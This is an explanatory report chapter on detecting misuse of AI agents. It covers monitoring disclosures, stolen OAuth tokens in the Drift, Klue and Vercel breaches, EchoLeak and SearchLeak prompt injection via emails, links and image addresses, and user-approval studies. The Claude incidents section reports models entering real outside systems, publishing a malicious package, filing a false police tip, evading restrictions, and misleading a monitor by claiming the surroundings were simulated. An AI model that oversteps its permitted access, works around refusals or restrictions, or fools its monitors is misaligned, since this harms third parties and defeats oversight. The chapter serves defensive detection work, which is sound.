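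About half the developers also describe a dedicated process for responding to incidents, though the level of detail varies a lot. Microsoft describes an interface that detects and blocks indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack the support agent suffered. OpenAI's framework mentions a monitoring and incident response plan but gives no operational details. Google DeepMind says it may add automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning if the model becomes able to undermine human control. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA have a clear way to trace outputs, which NVIDIA does by embedding watermarks.

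The comparison covers only public documents, and Sidhu and colleagues say it doesn't reflect the full scope of internal practice. A developer that doesn't mention user monitoring may still do a great deal of it, and a clear description doesn't establish that the monitoring works or covers all traffic. Anthropic is rated clear on output monitoring, yet for 11 months its biological weapons filters didn't run on the contractors' chats. Some of the ratings are also debatable. Sidhu and colleagues rate xAI as vague on bug bounties, although their own summary of xAI's policy describes a disclosure programme that includes them.

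A customer choosing a supplier could use the table to prepare questions about what it leaves out, such as which traffic the monitoring skips, how long detection takes and how often the supplier tests it.

### When Claude models acted on real systems

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 give a rare view of how such monitoring performs in practice. In several cases, Claude models took harmful or unauthorised actions on real outside systems during tests and internal use. No attacker was steering the models, but the evidence was still a log of tool calls that somebody had to read, as in the support-agent case.

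| Case | Event | Detection | Disclosure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | 9 September | Much wider search of old records |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model enter three organisations' systems | Earliest in April | 24 July | Organisations from 27 July, public 30 July | Tests stopped on 23 July; new monitors and stricter rules for test partners by 31 August |
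| Claude Mythos 5 acts outside its permitted scope in UK government tests | Before August | By 4 August | 4 August | Internet access no longer standard in these tests |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | Police 7 October, public by 9 October | Training changes; live internet access suspended for internal evaluations |

#### Evidence that nobody had searched

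The first two rows describe security exercises in which a model had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic ran the models without their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. It told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside partner, had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 24 July, Anthropic had found all three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for roughly three months. When Anthropic notified the three organisations,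 it could reach only two at first, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

The review had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic says in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, that staff came across them in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The runs included the January incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

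Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, like the pair of filters above. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. Human reviewers would have needed about 767,000 hours at five minutes per transcript. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that the transcripts contain no other similar case, but weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct, because the people who designed the search knew what the four incidents looked like.

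#### How the new monitors performed

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The security filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these tests on cases it already understood, so detection rates may well be lower for new kinds of incident.

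Another monitor, which reviews sessions afterwards and considers the model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model published a malicious software package on a public site and 15 real systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor mistakenly accepted this and treated the actions as harmless.

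In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results from the incident without the earlier context, and the copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. A monitor that assesses the actions and tool results before it reads the model's explanation might therefore be harder to mislead, though the experiment didn't test one.

Human investigators had a similar difficulty. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, partly because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. Six weeks later it withdrew that view, judging that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also said it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed. Analysts can avoid this mistake by recording an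 agent's actions as facts and its stated reasons as claims.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out several changes that followed: closer monitoring, better-isolated test environments and requirements for partners that run models without safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the pause in some training on 1 September.

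According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and affected real people and organisations. Isolation wouldn't have been enough, because the testers had opened a live connection on purpose. Testers who need such a connection have to monitor what the model does with it during the test.

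#### The false police tip

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a milder group of cases in four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach protected data, and evading limits in the model's own web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

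In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders and indicated that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

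The 81-day delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. The website's spam marking kept investigators from wasting effort on the tip, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on that. The police said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information.

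A rule that flags every form an agent submits to an outside website could have raised an alert on 18 July. But the test was built around random web pages, so the rule would also have flagged many harmless forms, and Anthropic would have needed a second filter, perhaps for government, medical and emergency sites. Fortune also quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the October cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Tool logs show this as a blocked action followed by another route to the same target, and the support company could write an alert for it too.

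## Detecting misuse of identities, credentials and permissions

A thief who copies an AI support agent's database token can query the database directly, and the agent's log of prompts and tool calls will show nothing unusual. The evidence is in the logs of the identity system and the database, which record the credential used, where the request came from and what the holder did.

### How an agent gets access

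The support agent could use several kinds of credential, and a stolen copy of each stays dangerous for a different length of time.

| Credential | How it works | What a thief can do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| API key | A fixed string that the agent sends with every request, such as its yearly key for the model supplier | Call the service until someone replaces the key |
| Service account login | A password, key or certificate for an account that software uses | Log in as the account and request new tokens |
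| OAuth access token | A token with stated permissions and a short life | Use those permissions until the token expires, often within an hour |
| OAuth refresh token | A longer-lived token that a program exchanges for new access tokens | Keep obtaining access tokens, possibly for months, though some systems also demand the program's own secret |

OAuth is a standard that lets a user or an administrator connect one program to another without sharing a password. When an employee connects an agent to a calendar and clicks "Allow", the calendar service issues the agent an access token and often a refresh token.

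Most of these are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on public comments about agents, warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. It lists Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession as one remedy. This protocol binds a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

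Hackers have also been stealing AI access tokens to run models at the victim's expense, a practice called "LLM-jacking", according to *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026). The support company might first notice this when its model supplier's bill jumps.

An agent can also act with a user's authority, which is called delegation. This is safer when the agent has its own identity and receives a token that covers only part of what the user may do. Some users instead give the agent a password or let it run under their own login. NIST describes this kind of sharing as already common. It is riskier because the agent can do everything the user can do, and the logs record the agent's actions as the user's.

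### Where the record loses track of who acted for whom

An employee, Ana, has set the agent to work on the overnight mail, and at 09:02 it needs the order for the broken kettle.

1. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Ana has logged in to the console with a password and a code from her phone. The agent proves separately that it is "support-agent", and the identity system gives it a one-hour database token.
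2. Authorisation decides whether to allow the request. The database checks the token's signature, expiry date and permissions. These include reading orders, so the database returns the record.
3. Logging preserves the result. The database writes that support-agent read order 20417 at 09:02.

The entry is correct, but it doesn't include Ana's name. Her name is in the console's log, and the complaint is in the agent's log. If all three logs carry the same session number, an investigator can join them. Otherwise, the investigator must match entries by time, which doesn't work when two employees run the agent at once.

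The trail can also break in other places:

- An engineer sets up a second agent for returns and reuses the "support-agent" account. The database log can't distinguish the two agents.
- The support agent asks a delivery agent to trace a parcel. The courier's log names only the delivery agent.
- The agent runs under Ana's login. The log shows that Ana read the order, and after a theft she would be the first suspect.

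Token exchange, an extension to OAuth, lets a token name both the person and the agent acting for that person. The database could then log "support-agent for Ana" and refuse any request that either of them lacks permission to make. NIST also points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which passes this context along a chain of agents and helps narrow authority at each handover.

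Even a complete chain identifies only whose authority the agent used. During the theft, the log would have shown "support-agent for Ana" for all five thousand customers, although Ana had requested none of the lookups. Two industry coalitions raised this problem in their comments to NIST. According to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, they want records that clearly separate what a human intended from what an agent did. The support company could partly address this by storing, with each query, the number of the email the agent was handling. An investigator would then see that the agent made all five thousand lookups while handling the same email.

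### NIST's concept paper on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 5 February 2026) proposes a project to work out how existing identity standards apply to agents. The project would run at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. The paper names six standards or groups of standards.

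| Standard | Function | Possible use for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Connects agents to outside tools and data | Finding and calling the order database |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issues tokens with stated permissions | Limiting the agent to reading orders |
| OpenID Connect | Adds proof of who logged in | Identifying Ana |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs cryptographic identities | Replacing a stored key with a separate identity for each copy of the agent |
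| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Closing the agent's accounts everywhere when the company retires it |
| Next Generation Access Control | Grants access according to attributes, and can change its policy when something happens | Withdrawing database access when an alert fires |

All of these standards except MCP predate the current generation of agents. Booth and colleagues say the standards leave much unsettled, and several of their questions affect detection. They ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. A one-task identity is less useful to a thief, but it has no history that a monitoring rule could compare with current behaviour. They also ask how to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Granting permissions generously would let more misuse pass the authorisation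 check, as the support-agent theft did.

The paper also asks how to judge the sensitivity of an answer that an agent assembles from several records, and how to determine whether the user may see it. The answer might be more sensitive than any single record, even if the user may see each of them. The paper's other questions are how an agent could convey the intent of an action, how to log actions and intent so that any alteration can be detected, and what limits the damage once a prompt injection has succeeded.

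The proposed project covers agents inside organisations. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so it wouldn't help the support company if customers began sending their own agents to ask for refunds.

NIST took comments until 2 April. Galluzzo (2026) counts more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the outline of a November conference talk, and describes the demonstration project as planned. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and an online resource hub (the page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"). NCCoE now takes feedback continuously and still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The practice guide that the concept paper names as the final product has not been published, so a company that wants to act now has to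 choose among the standards itself.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, so Drift's maker, Salesloft, held tokens for all of those companies. With the tokens, the attacker didn't need to trick the chatbot or exploit a flaw in Salesforce.

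*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the theft. Salesloft published its own account in a series of notices, now on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The notices include findings from Mandiant, the Google-owned firm Salesloft hired to investigate. The following timeline combines the two accounts.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Stage |
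|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Start of the intrusion, by Mandiant's dating; by June the attacker has downloaded code from Salesloft's GitHub account and added a guest user | Access |
| Unpublished | Attacker enters Drift's cloud systems and takes customers' tokens | Access |
| 8 to 18 August | Attacker exports data from customers' Salesforce systems | Data theft |
| 9 August | Attacker reads mail in a few Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift Email | Data theft |
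| 20 August | Salesloft detects a "security issue", revokes Drift's Salesforce connections and asks administrators to reconnect | Detection, revocation, first notice |
| 26 August | Google describes the theft publicly | Public notice |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of email tokens, revokes them and warns that every token connected to Drift may be compromised | Second revocation, wider notice |
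| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline | Containment |
| 30 September | Mandiant concludes its investigation | End of investigation |

Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens on the day it detected the problem, but that was 12 days after the data theft began and 151 days after the attacker first got in.

The first notice also gave customers little reason to investigate. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that it didn't indicate that anyone had already stolen the tokens. The notice described the revocation as a precaution and assured customers without a Salesforce connection that the issue didn't affect them. Google's finding on 28 August showed that this assurance was wrong. The stolen email tokens had apparently stayed valid for eight days after Salesloft revoked the Salesforce ones.

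Elastic, a software company that used Drift, received no notice that the theft had affected it, but it investigated anyway and found one exposed email account. Customers that waited to hear from Salesloft may have missed similar exposures.

Some of the attack remains unexplained. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't disclosed how the attacker got into its GitHub account or why the company kept the tokens in that cloud environment. Mandiant later reported that the attacker had used Salesloft's personal access tokens for GitHub and copied secrets from environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it runs. Mandiant didn't explain how the attacker got the GitHub tokens.

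#### The attack in one victim's logs

Cloudflare (2025), the network company, published a timeline of how the attack affected it, with key events timed to the second. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system at 22:14 on 12 August and listed every type of data there. Over the next four days, the attacker looked up how Cloudflare organised its support cases, counted accounts and users, and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August, the attacker logged in from a different address, started a single bulk export at 11:11:56 and had the text of Cloudflare's support cases by 11:15:18. At 11:15:42 the attacker deleted the export job to hide it, but other logs survived.

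An alert on the first login would have given a Cloudflare analyst more than four days to stop the export, while an alert on the export itself would have given less than three and a half minutes. Cloudflare received neither alert and learned of the theft only on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it.

The stolen text contained more credentials, because customers sometimes paste keys into support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data, saw no sign of misuse, and replaced them all. Its customers received formal notice on 2 September, 16 days after the export.

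### Signals of misuse

Five signals cover most of what a monitoring team can look for in these logs.

| Signal | How to detect it | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Token used from a new place | Compare each request's network address with a list of expected ones | The supplier moves to new servers |
| Unusual query volume | Count the records returned, not just the queries | A busy season or a backup |
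| New permission grant | Report every grant to someone other than the person who made it | Ordinary project work |
| Dormant credential in use | Flag any use after, say, 90 days of silence | A yearly report |
| Decoy credential in use | Flag every attempt | A security test |

The address check is often easiest for connections between companies, because a supplier's software usually runs on a few servers. After the theft, Clari/Salesloft published the addresses that Drift uses and told partners to investigate any successful connection from any other address. If Cloudflare had applied such a rule on 12 August, the first login would have triggered it. The rule fails if the attacker sends requests through the supplier's own servers.

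Ordinary login alerts are poor at detecting the misuse of valid OAuth tokens. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes bulk data theft from Salesforce that produced none of the traditional sign-in anomalies. A service that receives a valid token doesn't require a password or phone code, so there is no failed password or unexpected prompt to trigger an alert.

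Which thefts a volume rule detects depends on what it counts. In a June 2026 theft through Klue, a market intelligence company, the attackers sent nearly a thousand queries within 15 minutes, according to SecuriTricks' *Klue Integration Abused in Salesforce Data Theft* (2026). A limit on queries would have caught that theft but missed the export from Cloudflare, which took one job. A limit on records returned could catch both.

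The attackers who breached Klue got in on 11 June with a key that Klue had created for a prototype and then abandoned, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*. They pushed out a code update that collected customers' OAuth tokens. Klue detected the breach the next day, as FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* records, and alerted customers on 13 June. By then, according to Datadog Security Labs, the attackers were already querying customers' systems. Klue detected its breach far sooner than Salesloft had, but the theft took only about 24 hours. An alert on the old key's first use could have come before any customer's token was lost, though it would have been better to delete the key when the prototype ended.

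New grants of access matter because attackers make them too. An attacker added a guest user to Salesloft's GitHub account well before the data theft in August. For the support agent, the permission to email outside addresses was the grant to watch. Alerts about new grants have to reach a second person, because an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account can dismiss alerts sent to that administrator.

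A decoy credential is one that no legitimate program or person has any reason to use. The support company could create a cloud access key with no permissions, paste it into an invented support case and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. This suits the way the Drift attacker worked, since Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords and Amazon cloud keys, which start with recognisable letters. Cloudflare's logs also show the attacker testing a customer's Cloudflare token on 9 August, so the attacker might well have tested a planted key too. The alarm would come only after the attacker had taken the data, but it could still have come days before Salesloft's notice.

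Decoys produce very few false alarms, though an agent may set one off. NIST warns that an agent pursuing a goal can find orphaned credentials and use them to widen its own access. If the support agent tries the decoy, the company needs to know about it even if no attacker is involved.

Teams can reduce false alarms from the other signals by combining them. Say the support company has 1,000 harmless sessions a day, of which 1 in 200 comes from a new address and 1 in 500 has unusual volume. Separate rules would raise seven false alerts a day. If the two causes are independent, a rule that requires both would raise

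1,000 × (1/200) × (1/500) = 0.01 false alerts a day,

or one every 100 days. In practice they aren't fully independent, since a supplier that moves to new servers may also copy all its data again. The combined rule would also have stayed silent during the attacker's first, quiet visit to Cloudflare. A company could therefore send single signals to a slower review and use the combination to wake someone at night.

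### Why ordinary baselines fit agents poorly

Many monitoring tools learn what is normal for an account and flag departures from it. For a person, the baseline includes working hours, usual locations and how fast someone can click. A fixed service, such as a nightly backup, makes nearly the same calls every day, so a new kind of call stands out.

An agent works at a machine's speed and at all hours, but its behavior varies somewhat like a person's. Thousands of requests at three in the morning may be routine, and a call it has never made before may be an attack or a sensible response to an unusual complaint. NIST notes that agents can unpredictably try several paths to a goal. An agent's behavior can also change overnight with a new model version, and an agent that exists for ten minutes has no established behavior to compare against.

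The support agent usually looks up one customer record for each message, so its total lookups rise with the number of messages. A high total can therefore be innocent, and a theft can leave the total within its normal range.

| Day | Messages | Records read | Most records for one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| Product recall | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Quiet day with a theft | 41 | 1,040 | 1,000 |

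The number of records per message immediately distinguishes the theft from the recall, which a daily limit on records cannot do because the recall has the higher total. To calculate it, the company has to join the database log to the agent's log, which is another reason to give both logs a common session number. The measure misses an attacker who spreads the theft over a thousand emails, so it doesn't replace the weekly review of the logs.

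The company can also keep a baseline for each type of agent and model version, so that a new copy can be compared with the past behaviour of earlier ones. This only works if each agent has its own identity. Government guidance summarised by Enterprise Security Tech recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges.

### The Vercel breach of 2026

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, suffered a breach in 2026 that also started with OAuth tokens at the maker of an AI product. Vercel (2026) traces the attack to Context.ai, whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and then their Vercel account, reached internal systems from there, and decrypted environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive. These variables can include API keys and database passwords, so the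 customers had to replace them.

Trend Micro dates the start of the Context.ai break-in to about February, when malware infected the company. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the company discovered an intruder in its cloud systems in March, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut down the affected product. It learned only on 19 April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. This was at least 19 days after it stopped the original intrusion. Shutting down the product did not cancel the access that users had granted through Google, because a token stolen from a system can keep working after that system is shut down. A company that finds an intruder near stored tokens is safer assuming that all of them have been stolen.

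Neither company has published when the attacker first entered Vercel's systems or when Vercel noticed, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April, later found a few more compromised accounts by searching its logs more widely, and closed the incident on 16 October.

Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, so it would have had trouble finding this exposure in a list of its suppliers. An employee had signed up for a consumer product with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings apparently permitted. That grant was the earliest signal Vercel had. An alert on new grants could have caught it that day, and an administrator could have found it later among the outside apps connected to the company's Google accounts. Vercel has published the app's identifier so that other organisations can check for it.

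## Watching user interfaces, approvals and changes to settings

The Vercel employee opened a route into the company by accepting one permissions screen. People can direct and stop AI systems through screens like that, so an attacker gains a lot by controlling what the screens show. Some attackers also send data out through the screen before anyone has finished reading it.

### How an interface becomes an attack vector

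Some assistants accept a question in a web address, so a link can open the assistant with the question already filled in. An attacker can put instructions in such a link and send it to an employee. If the assistant acts on the text as soon as the page opens, clicking the link has the same effect as typing the attacker's instructions. The link leads to the assistant's real website, so a filter that checks a site's reputation lets it through.

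Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* describes a variant in which a finance analyst asks an assistant to summarise what looks like a trusted news page. The page's address contains hidden instructions in its fragment, the part after the # sign. The analyst sees nothing odd, but the assistant includes the fragment in its prompt, and the summary can be misleading or incomplete. Browsers don't send fragments to websites, so the instructions would normally be missing from the site's log and the company's network log, but they would be in the assistant's own input log.

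Web pages and emails can contain text that people can't see, such as white letters on a white background. A monitoring program can compare the text the model received with the visible text and flag any difference. It will raise some false alarms, because many newsletters hide a harmless line of preview text.

Attackers can use images to get data out. To display a picture from the web, a browser requests it from an address, and that address can contain data. If an attacker gets the model to write an image address that includes a customer's phone number, the attacker's server receives the number when the browser requests the picture. The employee sees at most a broken image. Suppliers defend against this by removing outside links from replies and giving the browser a content security policy, which lists the sites it may load content from.

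Approval boxes can also mislead by leaving out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damage or expose files, gives the example of a box that asks permission to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work on "approval laundering", in which the system executes a different action from the one the user approved. It also points out that the request itself may not include the facts a person needs to judge it. An employee at the support company might reasonably approve an email to an outside address without knowing that the agent read five thousand customer records a minute earlier.

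| Route | Where it leaves a trace | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Link with instructions | Assistant's input log; network log | A fragment; a network log that keeps only site names |
| Hidden text | Difference between the text the model received and the visible text | Harmless hidden text in ordinary mail |
| Image that sends data out | Browser requests for images with long or unusual addresses | A trusted site that passes the request on |
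| Misleading approval box | Difference between the displayed description and the executed tool call | No record of what the box displayed |

### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot combined several of these routes. Aim Security found EchoLeak, the 2025 email flaw that received a CVE number. Another security company, Varonis, found SearchLeak a year later.

| | EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) |
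|---|---|---|
| Report to Microsoft | January 2025 | Unpublished |
| First attempt at a fix | April 2025 | Unpublished |
| Working fix | May 2025 | By 4 June 2026 |
| Microsoft's CVE notice | 11 June 2025 | 4 June 2026 |
| Researchers' disclosure | 11 June 2025 | 15 June 2026 |
| What the victim had to do | Use Copilot normally | Click one link |
| Known attacks on customers | None | None |

#### An email that Copilot picked up by itself

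Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business. Later, when the employee asks Copilot a work question, Copilot searches the employee's mail and files for relevant material and also retrieves the attacker's email. Instructions in that email make Copilot put sensitive information into an image address, and the browser requests the image when it displays the reply.

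Microsoft had a defence at each step, but all of them failed. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but it missed the ones in the email, which were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from replies, but it recognised only one way of writing a link. The content security policy blocked images from unknown sites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee couldn't see where the strange reply came from.

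Aim knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack, according to its own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft found further problems in May, after its first attempt at a fix. Aim's co-founder said the repair took five months in total, which he called very high for this kind of flaw. He said the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

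#### A protection that ran too late

SearchLeak started with a link to Copilot's search page. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Copilot treated the search text in the link as instructions, searched the victim's mailbox, and put what it found, such as an email's subject line, into an image address. Subject lines can contain login codes that are still valid for a few minutes.

Microsoft's protection turned any formatting code in a reply into harmless plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived and requested the image before the protection ran. An analyst who read the finished reply would have seen the image address as plain text and could easily have concluded that the protection had worked.

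The image request got past the content security policy through Bing, which was on the list of permitted sites and whose image search fetched any address it received. Bing was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025, so blocking the Teams route had left a similar one open. Varonis recommends checking every permitted site for services that fetch outside addresses.

Nobody has published when Microsoft learned of SearchLeak, so outsiders can't calculate how long the fix took. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists 30 April as the date Microsoft reserved the CVE number, but a supplier can reserve numbers before it needs them. For comparison, Varonis had earlier found Reprompt, which used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* says Microsoft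 was told of that flaw in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. An AI-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another crafted-link flaw found by Varonis, which Microsoft patched after SearchLeak, in August 2026.

#### What a customer could have seen

ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to look for Copilot search links with unusual or encoded queries and for abnormal connections to Bing's image service. Both checks require logs of full web addresses. Because web traffic is encrypted, many companies log only site names, and in their logs a SearchLeak attack would look like an employee visiting Microsoft and then Bing.

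Customers also can't judge how exposed they were from their own repair times. Microsoft told customers in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) that it had already fully fixed SearchLeak and that they didn't need to do anything. A customer that measures repair time from when it learns of a flaw would record zero, however long the flaw had been open.

### Whether people check what they approve

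Many companies rely on a person to catch what the filters miss. The support company's console, for example, prompts an employee to approve refunds above €100. The protection this gives depends on how often people refuse bad requests, and two experiments in 2026 measured something close to that rate.

#### Agents that did more than the user asked

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or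 "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Asked every time | Model reviewed first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests seen | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when shown | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions that ran in the end | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s, with set-up |

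Showing people fewer requests didn't make them better at refusing those that went beyond the task. The model review removed 8 harmless requests, so 7 of the remaining 10 went beyond the task, compared with 7 of 18 for people who saw everything. Participants still approved nearly half of those 7.

More surprisingly, people who wrote their own rules approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent made a request. Part of the gap may be because wary participants who chose "never" weren't asked again. But that can't explain all of it, because more unrequested actions also ran overall. People who wrote their own rules felt no less in control than the other participants.

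These figures reflect more than careless clicking. Some participants probably wanted the extra help, and between 84% and 100% of each group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The actions were simulated, so mistakes had no real consequences, and Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Still, 35% of the people who saw every request let the assistant read private messages unrelated to the task. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

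#### Agents under an attacker's control

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has manipulated their agent. The 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or handling mail, and didn't know the experiment was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

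| Warning | Participants | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed notice | 183 | 8.6% |
| Reminder that stayed on screen | 60 | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupted the work | 60 | 25.0% |

Even with the best warning, three-quarters of people did not notice the attack. The gain also depended on how easily people could check the agent's work. In a web search task, the interrupting alert raised the share who noticed from about 10% to 50%. In the mail task, which resembles the support company's, the share rose only from 9% to 15%. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing the stronger warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-built system.

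Technical expertise didn't help either. With the fixed notice, 6.8% of the technical professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. The groups are too small to show that experts do worse, but a company shouldn't assume that its engineers are safer reviewers.

#### Reports from ordinary use

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 real-world reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request didn't make the action's effect clear. Some reports had both problems. People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the numbers help explain failures but don't measure how often users approve requests without reading them.

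*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users could often avoid constant permission requests only by letting a language model decide, with little or no control over how it did so.

#### What makes approval work better

The most reliable improvement is to block actions that nobody should approve, rather than ask users about them. A limit of ten customer records per message, for example, works whether or not the employee is paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some altogether. It also recommends a way to undo actions, so that users don't have to catch every mistake beforehand. Undoing works for a changed file but not for customer data that has left the company.

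The same study proposes that requests should preview an action's effects. It treats the benefit of previews as a hypothesis, along with the widespread belief that people review less closely as requests pile up. The support company could still add previews with little effort. Its approval box should show "Send 5,000 customer records to an address never used before", not "Send summary email". Ordinary code should generate that text from the actual tool call, because an attacker who controls the agent can also control how the agent describes its actions. To prevent approval laundering, the mail service should accept only the exact recipient, text and attachments that the employee approved.

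When a reviewer refuses a request, the agent has to stop too. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described refusing several requests, only for the agent to carry on by another approach. If a reviewer approves 40% of unwanted requests and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts is approved is about 78%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a refusal may make the reviewer more alert or more tired, but a company can prevent repeated attempts by ending the session after a security-related refusal.

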